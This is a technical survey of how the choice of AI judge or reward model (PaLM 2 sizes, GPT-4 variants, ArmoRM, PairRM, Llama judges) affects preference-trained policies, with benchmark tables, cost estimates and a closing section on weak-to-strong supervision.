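Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model family, as judges of Reddit summaries. They also swapped the order of the two summaries and counted how often each judge chose the same position both times.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
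| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

They then trained one policy on the Large model's labels and another on the Extra-Small model's. Both policies were Extra-Small models, so the weaker judge was no larger than the policy trained on its labels. The labels covered about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and each run used a reward model trained on its judge's labels.

The Extra-Small judge agreed with people 15 points less often than the Large judge, but people liked the policy trained with it almost as much. They preferred the policy trained with the Large judge to the baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained with the Extra-Small judge 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and correcting for length brought both figures to 59%.

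The p-value accounts for variation between ratings, but not for variation between training runs with the same judge. A separate human evaluation by Lee and colleagues gives a rough idea of the total noise. In that evaluation, a policy trained with the same Large judge and prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time instead of 71%, a bigger difference than the one between the two judges.

The real difference could also be larger than three points, because people never compared the two policies directly. When Lee and colleagues gave one judge two different prompts, the resulting policies beat the baseline 67% and 63% of the time. From those rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better policy would win about 54% of direct comparisons, but people preferred it in 59%.

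How the researchers used the weak judge mattered at least as much as its size. When the Extra-Small model scored summaries directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, the resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time. People preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained with a reward model in 60% of direct comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length.

### Why a 15-point gap in agreement can have little effect

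Much of the Extra-Small judge's poor agreement came from pairs on which it had no clear preference. If a judge picks whichever summary comes second in both orders, averaging the two results gives the pair a soft label near 50–50. The agreement score rounds that label to one side and counts it as fully right or fully wrong, but the label has little effect on the reward model during training.

If the rounded labels on these undecided pairs are right half the time, the Extra-Small judge must be right on about 79% of the pairs it judges consistently to reach 62.7% overall. The same rough calculation gives 84% for the Large judge, so the accuracy gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. The weaker judge still provides less information, since it is consistent on only 44% of pairs, compared with 82% for the Large judge. To match the Large judge, it would need about 2.6 times as many pairs if the undecided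 pairs add neither signal nor noise, or nearly five times as many if every label counts in full.

Other comparisons of judges show a similar pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that when GPT-3.5 and Claude named a winner, they agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 named a winner far more often. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compared GPT-4o with Meta's open model Llama 3.3. Across six sets of comparisons, the two judges gave the same verdict only 30.5% to 76.5% of the time, but they picked opposite winners in at most 13.5% of cases. In most of the other disagreements, one judge called a tie.

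Training a reward model also averages out some of the errors. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on the Large judge's labels matched held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the Extra-Small judge's. This 7.8-point gap was about half the gap between the judges themselves. Some of the narrowing may be due to the test pairs, since the judges' figures cover only pairs with confident human labels.

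A judge that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong. People agreed with one another on only 73% to 77% of these summary pairs. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) examined cases where a weak model contradicted the human label and found that the model chose the better response nearly half the time.

### Five judges and one set of responses

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on training a family of open models, compares five models as judges. The researchers had each judge annotate the same 10,000 random UltraFeedback prompts with their responses. They then trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the average over all 12 and the scores on five of them.

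| Judge | Average | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) | IFEval (exact instructions) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 75.3 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 75.1 | 86.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 75.5 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 74.8 | 86.6 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

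The researchers concluded that the judges performed similarly, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. This is reasonable, since the averages span only 0.7 points. The largest open model came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o, and its policy had the highest score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the evaluator. But the weakest open judge had 70 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge with seven or eight billion would perform.

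A difference of 0.7 points also matters more because preference training added little to the average. In a separate test of training settings on UltraFeedback, an early Tulu model scored 55.7 before preference training and 57.3 after it with the best settings. If the five policies in the judge comparison started from a similar model, GPT-4o's labels added about 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B's about 0.9, just over half as much. However, poor training settings could do far more damage than a weaker judge. One choice of settings lowered the average to 46.8 with the same preference data.

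Many of the benchmarks are also poorly suited to measuring a judge's effect. MMLU, for example, tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model learns few new facts from 10,000 preference pairs. MMLU scores ranged only from 64.3 to 64.8. More than half of the difference between the best and worst policies' averages across all 12 benchmarks came from IFEval and AlpacaEval, which depend more on how a model responds to instructions.

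*Tulu 3* doesn't report how much scores varied between repeated runs in the judge comparison, but it does for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The team ran most of its preference-data experiments on the smaller model. The difference between the best and worst judges is probably real if DPO on that model varies as little as fine-tuning did, but it could easily be chance if DPO varies as much as fine-tuning did on the larger model.

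The individual scores don't consistently favour one judge either. The policy trained on Llama 3.1 70B's labels came last on HumanEval but first on HumanEval+, which uses the same programming problems with stricter tests. On AlpacaEval it trailed the others by at least two points. A win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that gap could also be partly due to chance.

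### Chat, safety, mathematics and code

For ordinary helpful conversation, a small judge may lose very little accuracy. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared ten judges with human labels on 1,000 pairs from each of three tasks. These are some of the results when the judges scored each response separately:

| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
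| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |

Replacing Qwen2 72B with the 7B version lowered the judge's score by about one point on helpfulness but 12 on harmlessness. All ten judges were within about six points of one another on helpfulness, which may help explain why the policies in *Tulu 3* were so similar. The table from He and colleagues shows where a weak judge makes more errors, but they didn't train a policy with each judge, so they didn't measure how much those errors would harm a policy.

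How the question was asked had an even larger effect on safety labels. When He and colleagues asked the judges to choose between two responses instead of scoring each one, GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness fell from 79.1% to 55.6% and Llama 3.1 405B's fell from 81.6% to 60.3%. Mistral 7B did better than either of them when it scored responses separately. A developer who compares judges under a single prompt may therefore be measuring how well the prompt suits each model.

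Mathematics and code are harder to judge because a fluent answer can be wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges web search and a way to run code, and tested them on long factual answers, mathematics and advanced programming. The tools made the judges' labels more accurate in many cases, but not all. For such tasks, spending money on checking answers could help more than spending it on a larger judge. In *Tulu 3*, the choice of judge changed the policy's scores on two mathematics benchmarks by less than one point.

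A stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge of style. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two human raters on code readability, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.83 and 0.91 with the two raters, while GPT-4 scored only 0.48 and 0.43. Twenty samples for each coding preference are too few to rank the models, but the results are a reason to check a judge on the task in question.

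Frontier judges also struggle when people's preferences are unusual or hard to put into a prompt. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether eight of them, including GPT-5.4, could predict which of two chatbot answers containing adverts people preferred, or whether people considered them tied. The best scores were 48.1% with labelled adverts and 50.3% with unlabelled ones. Training on human comparisons raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 40.3% to 50.5% with labelled adverts and from 36.5% to 55.8% with unlabelled ones.

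Judges with similar accuracy can favour different responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini preferred the longer response 11.3 percentage points more often than people did. It also favoured its own responses by 10.0 points relative to human labels and a group of control judges, whereas Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2 points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four judges it compared. Swapping one judge for another can therefore change the length and style of a policy's responses without much affecting its benchmark average.

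### Robust training or insensitive tests

If training with different judges gives similar results, it could mean that training tolerates the judges' errors or that the evaluation is too coarse to detect the harm, and there is evidence for both explanations.

A consistent change in the labels can greatly change a policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had PaLM 2 Large choose between pairs of new responses from an Extra-Small policy throughout DPO training. When they told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from 120 to 40, while their quality stayed above the baseline. Only the judge's instructions had changed. If switching to a weaker judge barely changes the policy, the most likely reason is that the weaker judge's labels mostly favor the same kinds of responses as the stronger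 judge's, and many of its errors cancel out.

Label quality can also matter less when the dataset is large. The Tulu researchers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining the same responses in more ways, and the average score hardly changed. Since the extra labels added so little, somewhat noisier labels may do little harm. Adding new prompts did help, so a developer with a fixed budget might gain more by labelling new prompts with a cheaper judge than by relabelling the old ones with a better one.

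The usual evaluations would miss a small loss in win rate. Suppose two policies beat a baseline about 70% of the time and their true win rates differ by three points, as in Lee and colleagues' results. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 3,700 independent comparisons per policy. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the smallest difference detectable with the same probability is about six points. Judging both policies on the same prompts reduces these numbers somewhat, and comparing the policies directly can also help.

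An AI evaluator adds noise. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the developers used Kimi K3, a large open model, to grade replies. Even with Kimi K3 set to answer as predictably as possible, two passes over the same replies agreed on only 88% to 90% of items, and a model's score could shift by several points between passes.

The judge swaps therefore show only that replacing one strong judge with another is unlikely to lower general benchmark scores by more than a few points. They don't show that the policies are equally good, and they offer less reassurance about safety, where small judges agree with people much less often.

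### What a labelled pair costs

The savings from a cheaper judge depend mainly on how many labels a project needs. Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06, using OpenAI's September 2023 prices of $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $60 per million written. For each label, the judge compared two responses in both orders, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. Reading accounted for almost nine tenths of the cost.

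A judge that costs a tenth as much per token would cut the cost of labelling all 92,000 summary pairs from about $5,300 to $530. The saving is modest for a dataset that a developer labels once and can use many times, so even a small improvement in the policy might justify paying for the better judge. The most accurate judge also isn't always the most expensive. The Tulu team chose GPT-4o partly because it cost less per request and could process large batches quickly.

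Giving a judge more compute doesn't guarantee better labels. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large write 16 rationales instead of one for each order of a pair, then averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt, which also takes more compute, lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

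Online training can require many more labels. Guo and colleagues' online policy overtook its offline counterpart after about 4,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 512,000 comparisons. At GPT-4's 2023 prices and Lee and colleagues' prompt length, labeling these would have cost about $25,000, even without written rationales.

Judges that reason at length before answering can cost far more per label. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write plans for alignment research. The expert judge was the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which could use up to 32,000 reasoning tokens. Using all of them would cost $1.92 per judgement at GPT-4's 2023 price for output tokens. The researchers treated training directly on Opus's scores as the upper limit of performance, but considered it impractical for ordinary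 language-model training.

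## Using ArmoRM and other reward models as annotators

Reward models usually cost less to run than prompted judges because they score a response in a single pass and write no text, and their labels can still produce a good policy. Labels from ArmoRM, an open reward model with eight billion parameters, led to much higher chat scores than labels from PairRM, a ranker about a twentieth of its size. In another experiment, a 70-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than a leading reward model, but changing the judge's prompt made a bigger difference. None of these experiments compared policies trained on ArmoRM's labels with policies trained on GPT-4's, so the main evidence for replacing GPT-4 with ArmoRM is benchmark accuracy.

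### How ArmoRM scores a response

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses marked to show which is better, but not by how much. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM to learn from the original ratings instead.

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from an earlier reward model, which was based on Llama 3 8B and trained on pairs of responses marked to show which was better. The earlier model converts a prompt and a response into 4,096 numbers. They added an output layer that uses those numbers to predict 19 ratings, which they call objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability.

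The new layer took little computation to train because the team left the rest of the network unchanged. They ran each example through the network once, saved the 4,096 numbers it produced, and fitted the new layer by linear regression on a CPU. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, so the team converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. Each dataset covered only some of the objectives, and the regression ignored the missing ratings. When two datasets rated helpfulness, the team kept the ratings as separate objectives because different judges had followed different rules.

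Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted part of the predicted verbosity rating from each one:

adjusted rating = rating − λ · verbosity

They chose a separate λ for each objective so that, across UltraFeedback's responses, the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity.

A second, much smaller network, called the gate, then combines the adjusted ratings into one score. It uses only the prompt to assign each objective a weight, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The gate should give more weight to safety for a prompt that might elicit a dangerous answer, and more to helpfulness for a maths question. The team trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, again leaving the main network unchanged.

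Suppose someone asks how to clean a car seat, and the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and truthfulness 0.4. With invented ratings, and λ set to 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for truthfulness, the length correction reverses the label:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Truthfulness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Score without the correction | 0.740 | 0.776 |
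| Score with the correction | 0.636 | 0.594 |

The correction removes the link with verbosity only on average, and only for data like UltraFeedback. Some length bias could return on other prompts, and the correction could also penalise an answer that needs to be long.

Score gaps as small as the one in this example are normal for ArmoRM. *reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model of similar size and found that the two responses in a pair typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM's scale and by 4 to 10 on Skywork's. The difference in scale doesn't affect standard DPO, which uses only the ranking. A method that uses the size of the gap, such as ODPO, would need rescaled scores when switching from one reward model to the other.

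### How much ArmoRM learned from GPT-4

GPT-4 rated at least 41% of the examples used to train ArmoRM on its 19 objectives. The eight datasets contain about 585,000 examples, including 240,000 from UltraFeedback, all rated by GPT-4. Human annotators rated the 35,000 examples from HelpSteer, or 6% of the total. Wang and colleagues don't name the raters for the other six datasets. If GPT-4 also rated the largest of these, Prometheus, which has 200,000 examples, its share would be about 75%.

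Wang and colleagues trained the gate on a different mixture of about a million pairs, roughly a third of them from UltraFeedback. Other large sets included Anthropic HH, with 157,000 pairs. These proportions cover only the parts trained for ArmoRM. The main network had already been trained on the earlier reward model's preference data, and adding the new output layer and gate did not change it.

ArmoRM is therefore partly a cheap way of reusing GPT-4 judgements that someone has already paid for. Good results with it wouldn't show that cheap judgements are as good as expensive ones. GPT-4 is also a less independent evaluator of policies trained with ArmoRM.

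### Benchmark accuracy against GPT-4

On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, ArmoRM was more accurate than two GPT-4 judges. Wang and colleagues report these scores, with an overall average that also includes some older test sets at half weight:

| Annotator | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
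| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Reward model ArmoRM started from | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs at lower cost. However, about half of its lead over GPT-4 Turbo came from reasoning, and its lead in ordinary chat was less than two points. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs of annotated maths solutions and 50,000 pairs about code, so some of the reasoning lead may reflect training on similar problems. ArmoRM may not have the same advantage when labelling other kinds of task.

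ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall than the model it started from, and almost 12 points higher on hard chat, though both use the same main network. The network evidently held information about quality that the original single score captured poorly. Better use of an existing model can therefore improve an annotator without making it larger.

### Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) give the clearest evidence that a better reward model can improve the policy. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranker that compares two responses at a time, to pick the best and the worst. They later repeated the experiment with ArmoRM as the annotator.

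In this design, the annotator determines both which two responses the policy learns from and which of them counts as better. Five responses can form 20 ordered pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and only one pair enters the training data. A better annotator can therefore help by selecting a better chosen response, even if the weaker annotator would have ranked the same two responses correctly.

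Meng and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine methods, and all nine did better with ArmoRM's labels. On AlpacaEval 2, the measure was the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the evaluator's preference for longer answers. The table gives five of the methods:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
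| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 |

The average increase across the nine methods was 7.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.7 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts. KTO's one-point increase on AlpacaEval 2 could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the increases for SimPO and DPO are too large for that. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, but the benchmark has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separated the methods poorly.

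PairRM's labels still provided most of the benefit. Before preference training, the model scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.3 on Arena-Hard. With DPO, PairRM's labels produced 64% of the improvement that ArmoRM's did on AlpacaEval 2 and 80% on Arena-Hard. With SimPO, they produced 68% and 81%. The much smaller annotator was therefore worth using, but replacing it with ArmoRM made more difference than any swap between strong judges in *Tulu 3*.

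Longer answers don't explain the improvement. Seven of the nine methods gave shorter AlpacaEval answers when trained on ArmoRM's labels, including SimPO, whose average length fell from 1,825 to 1,777. DPO's answers grew from 1,883 to 2,000, but the length-controlled win rate should correct for most of that increase.

### Changed settings and side effects

The SimPO comparison has a complication, because the training settings changed along with the annotator. SimPO resembles DPO but does without a reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and training aims for a gap of at least γ between the two responses:

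loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Meng and colleagues set β to 2.5 and γ to 1.4 with PairRM's labels, then raised them to 10 and 3 with ArmoRM's. The target gap in average log-probability, γ/β, thus fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the loss became four times as sensitive to changes in the actual gap. Some of SimPO's nine-point gain may come from these settings. But the other methods also improved, and the paper describes no new settings for them, so the annotator probably accounts for much of the gain.

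The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could matter even more. When Meng and colleagues trained the model with SimPO at three learning rates, it scored 38.8, 44.6 and 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The ArmoRM comparison uses the highest score. At half the learning rate used for that run, the model scored 44.6, no better than the earlier model trained on PairRM's labels at the full rate. A developer who changes annotators without tuning the learning rate could miss the whole improvement.

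The high chat score also came with lower accuracy on other tests. At the highest learning rate, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. At the middle rate, GSM8K fell by only 1.5 points and MMLU rose slightly. The policy's reasoning therefore got worse at the highest rate even though ArmoRM scores well on reasoning in RewardBench.

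A separate GSM8K test, with worked examples in the prompt, suggests that the training method was the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The model scored 68.7% before SimPO, 50.7% after SimPO with PairRM's labels, and 55.7% with ArmoRM's. Adding a loss term for imitating the chosen responses to the ArmoRM run raised accuracy to 64.1%, a larger gain than switching from PairRM to ArmoRM had given. It also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

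People also judged a model that Meng and colleagues made by training Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on ArmoRM's labels with SimPO. The training raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4 without much change on GSM8K or MMLU. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, it rose from 36th to 25th and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than ten billion parameters. This is good evidence that ArmoRM's labels can lead to answers that people prefer. But the model scored 17 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which is hard to reconcile with 25th place, so the improvement was probably smaller than that benchmark suggests.

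### A 70B judge against a 27B reward model

A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that its labels will be better than a judge's. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. At the time, the reward model ranked first on RewardBench with 94.3, and the judge ranked 40th with 84.0. Each annotator scored four responses to every prompt, and the researchers used the scores to build pairs for DPO. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model from *Tulu 3* that had not yet had preference training.

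The judge's labels gave the better policy on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. GPT-4 models scored four of the six benchmarks, but LiveBench and the Eurus suite check answers against known solutions, so bias in GPT-4's scoring can't explain the whole difference. The difference is still small compared with the total benefit of training. In a related experiment, training on the same judge's labels raised the average over five benchmarks from 34.0 to 43.5, and 1.4 points is about a seventh of that gain.

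He and colleagues suggest that a language model captures overall quality better when it predicts a score as text, and that RewardBench undervalues such judges. Ties are another possible explanation. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9, and the scores of two responses most often differed by 0 or 1. Tied responses can't form a preference pair, so ties would have removed many of the closest comparisons. A reward model almost never produces an exact tie, so it would rank those responses, often on a poor basis.

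Two other results from the same study fit this explanation. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave a policy 1.3 points better than training on pairs whose scores differed by 1. Replacing the judge's single most likely score with the average of five sampled scores lowered the policy's result by 1.9 points, and replacing it with an average of the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities lowered it by 1.4. Both methods turn ties into small differences. If ties are the reason, a developer could get some of the same benefit from a reward model by discarding pairs with very similar scores.

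### Six ways to prompt the judge

The wording of the judge's prompt changed the policy's score by up to 3.1 points, more than twice the difference between the judge and the reward model. He and colleagues tested six wordings with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and again with prompts from UltraFeedback instead of ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The table gives the policy's average over five benchmarks. Three averages from the repeat tests differ from the published figures, which contained small arithmetic errors.

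| What the judge did | Llama judge | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored one response at a time | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Scored two together | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Scored two with a guide to the scale | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Scored two after explaining | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Scored two with a guide and an explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Scored two after answering questions written for the task | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

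The simplest prompt was best in all three tests, and the most elaborate was worst. Replacing the Llama judge with the Qwen judge changed the best result by only 0.03 points. Scoring responses separately also improved safety labels in *Direct Advantage Regression*, so the benefit isn't limited to this pipeline.

The judge in the reward-model comparison used this simplest form of scoring. If the averages are comparable, the reward model's policy would have scored about 42.1, higher than the policies from all five prompts that showed the Llama judge two responses. The result therefore favours a well-prompted judge over a reward model, but a developer with a poor prompt might do better with the reward model. The study repeated the prompt comparison with other models and data, but made the reward-model comparison with only one judge, one reward model and one policy.

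### Scoring with two open models

It is also possible to score responses without training a reward model at all. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, took two open models from the same family, one better at following people's preferences than the other, and scored a response by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

score = log( π_strong(y|x) / π_weak(y|x) )

Dividing by the weaker model's probability removes much of the effect of length and common wording, which make a response more or less likely under both models. For example, suppose the stronger model gives response A a log-probability of −80 and the weaker model gives it −95, while response B gets −60 and −62. B is more likely under both models, but A gets the higher score, 15 against 2, because the gap between the two models' log-probabilities is larger for A.

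This is the same calculation as DPO's implicit reward, except that the two models need not be from before and after DPO training. Xu and colleagues tested 221 pairs of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. The further apart the two models were on Arena-Hard, the more accurate their combined scores were on RewardBench. When the models were about equally good, accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing. In two model families trained by repeated rounds of DPO, comparing the latest model with the original base model worked better than comparing it with the version from the previous round.

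A model's score depended heavily on how the researchers extracted its judgements. A Mistral 7B model trained with DPO scored 50.0 on RewardBench when they simply asked it to judge responses, but 77.2 when they divided its probabilities by those of a version that had had only imitation training. They then used another model to sort the prompts by type and added written instructions for safety and reasoning prompts, but not for general chat. This raised the score to 82.6, compared with about 85 for GPT-4 Turbo and 90.4 for ArmoRM. A model that fails as a prompted judge can therefore still hold useful information about which responses people prefer.

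The method needs no new labels, but it still depends on existing preference data, because the stronger model learned from such data during its own DPO training. When Xu and colleagues instead combined the imitation-trained model with the base model, neither of which had received preference training, the resulting labels barely helped, raising the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.9 to 23.3. With the added instructions, the score reached 27.5.

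### Two benchmarks, two winners

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on labels from ArmoRM and from their own method. They drew the preference pairs from 32 responses to each prompt.

| Annotator | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 | 22.3 |
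| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 48.2 | 1,651 | 30.6 |
| Dr. SoW, no added instructions | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 | 34.6 |
| Dr. SoW, instructions chosen for each prompt | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 | 37.4 |
| Dr. SoW, safety instructions throughout | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 | 39.4 |

ArmoRM was far ahead on the length-controlled win rate but well behind on Arena-Hard, and length probably explains much of the reversal. ArmoRM's policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the best Dr. SoW policy wrote longer ones. Without the length correction, ArmoRM's lead over that policy on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 14.5 points to 2.1. Arena-Hard has no such correction, and the policy with the longest answers scored highest there. Which annotator is better therefore depends partly on how long an answer the developer will accept.

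The Arena-Hard result is even less certain because scores vary between training runs. Meng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels, and their policy scored 36.5 on Arena-Hard, 5.9 points above the one that Xu and colleagues trained. Dr. SoW beat ArmoRM by only slightly more, 6.8 points. One difference between the ArmoRM runs is that Meng and colleagues drew their pairs from five responses, while Xu and colleagues used 32. An annotator with more responses to choose from has more chances to pick one that it overrates, although this may not be why Xu and colleagues' policy scored lower.

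### When to use a reward model

ArmoRM is best suited to annotating large numbers of general chat prompts. If the instructions, a prompt and one response total 500 tokens, scoring five responses to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would cost about $4,800 at GPT-4's 2023 input price. Scoring 32 responses per prompt would cost about $31,000. An eight-billion-parameter reward model could do the same work on a developer's own hardware. ArmoRM also suits UltraFeedback prompts because it was trained on that dataset, so its good results there are weaker evidence of how well it would do on other kinds of prompt.

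For an unfamiliar domain, a developer should check a reward model against some human labels before using it. ArmoRM's gate weights objectives based on the prompt, and it may weight them badly for prompts unlike those in its ten training sets. General-purpose judges can also fail on unusual tastes, and in *LLMAdBench* a small model trained on human comparisons did better than any of these judges. If a developer already has such comparisons, training a small annotator on them may be a better use of money than paying for a larger judge.

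A prompted judge has an advantage when the developer's criteria are unusual, because the developer can write them into the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did when they wanted shorter answers. ArmoRM can be adjusted too, but in a more limited way. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) ignored ArmoRM's combined score and mixed selected objectives, such as honesty and safety, to create preferences for training a one-billion-parameter Llama model. This works only if the 19 objectives cover what the developer wants, and none of them measures, for example, whether a reply follows a company's refund policy.

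Reward models are least suitable as the only check on long or factual answers. ArmoRM can't look up a claim or run a program, and it learned to rate truthfulness from scores that GPT-4 had assigned to other answers. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, its labels had mixed effects on truthfulness. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised the SimPO policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60.7 to 63.9 but lowered the DPO policy's from 59.0 to 56.3. When answers depend on facts or working code, a judge that can search and run programs can at least examine the evidence, though these tools don't always help.

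## Annotators no stronger than the model they train

An annotator can be much smaller than the policy and still provide useful labels if it was trained on labels for the same kind of task. In dialogue experiments, an annotator with 125 million parameters helped policies up to a hundred times its size about as much as human labels did. It disagreed with people on 40% of response pairs, but mostly on pairs where GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell which response was better either. Models can also label their own responses. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the model improved over two rounds of training, though its answers more than doubled in length.

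### Weak supervisors and stronger students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to supervise larger ones. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the small model stood in for the human supervisor.

They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their measure was

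performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 75%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered two thirds of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to bring it out. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

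Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to only 61.5%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

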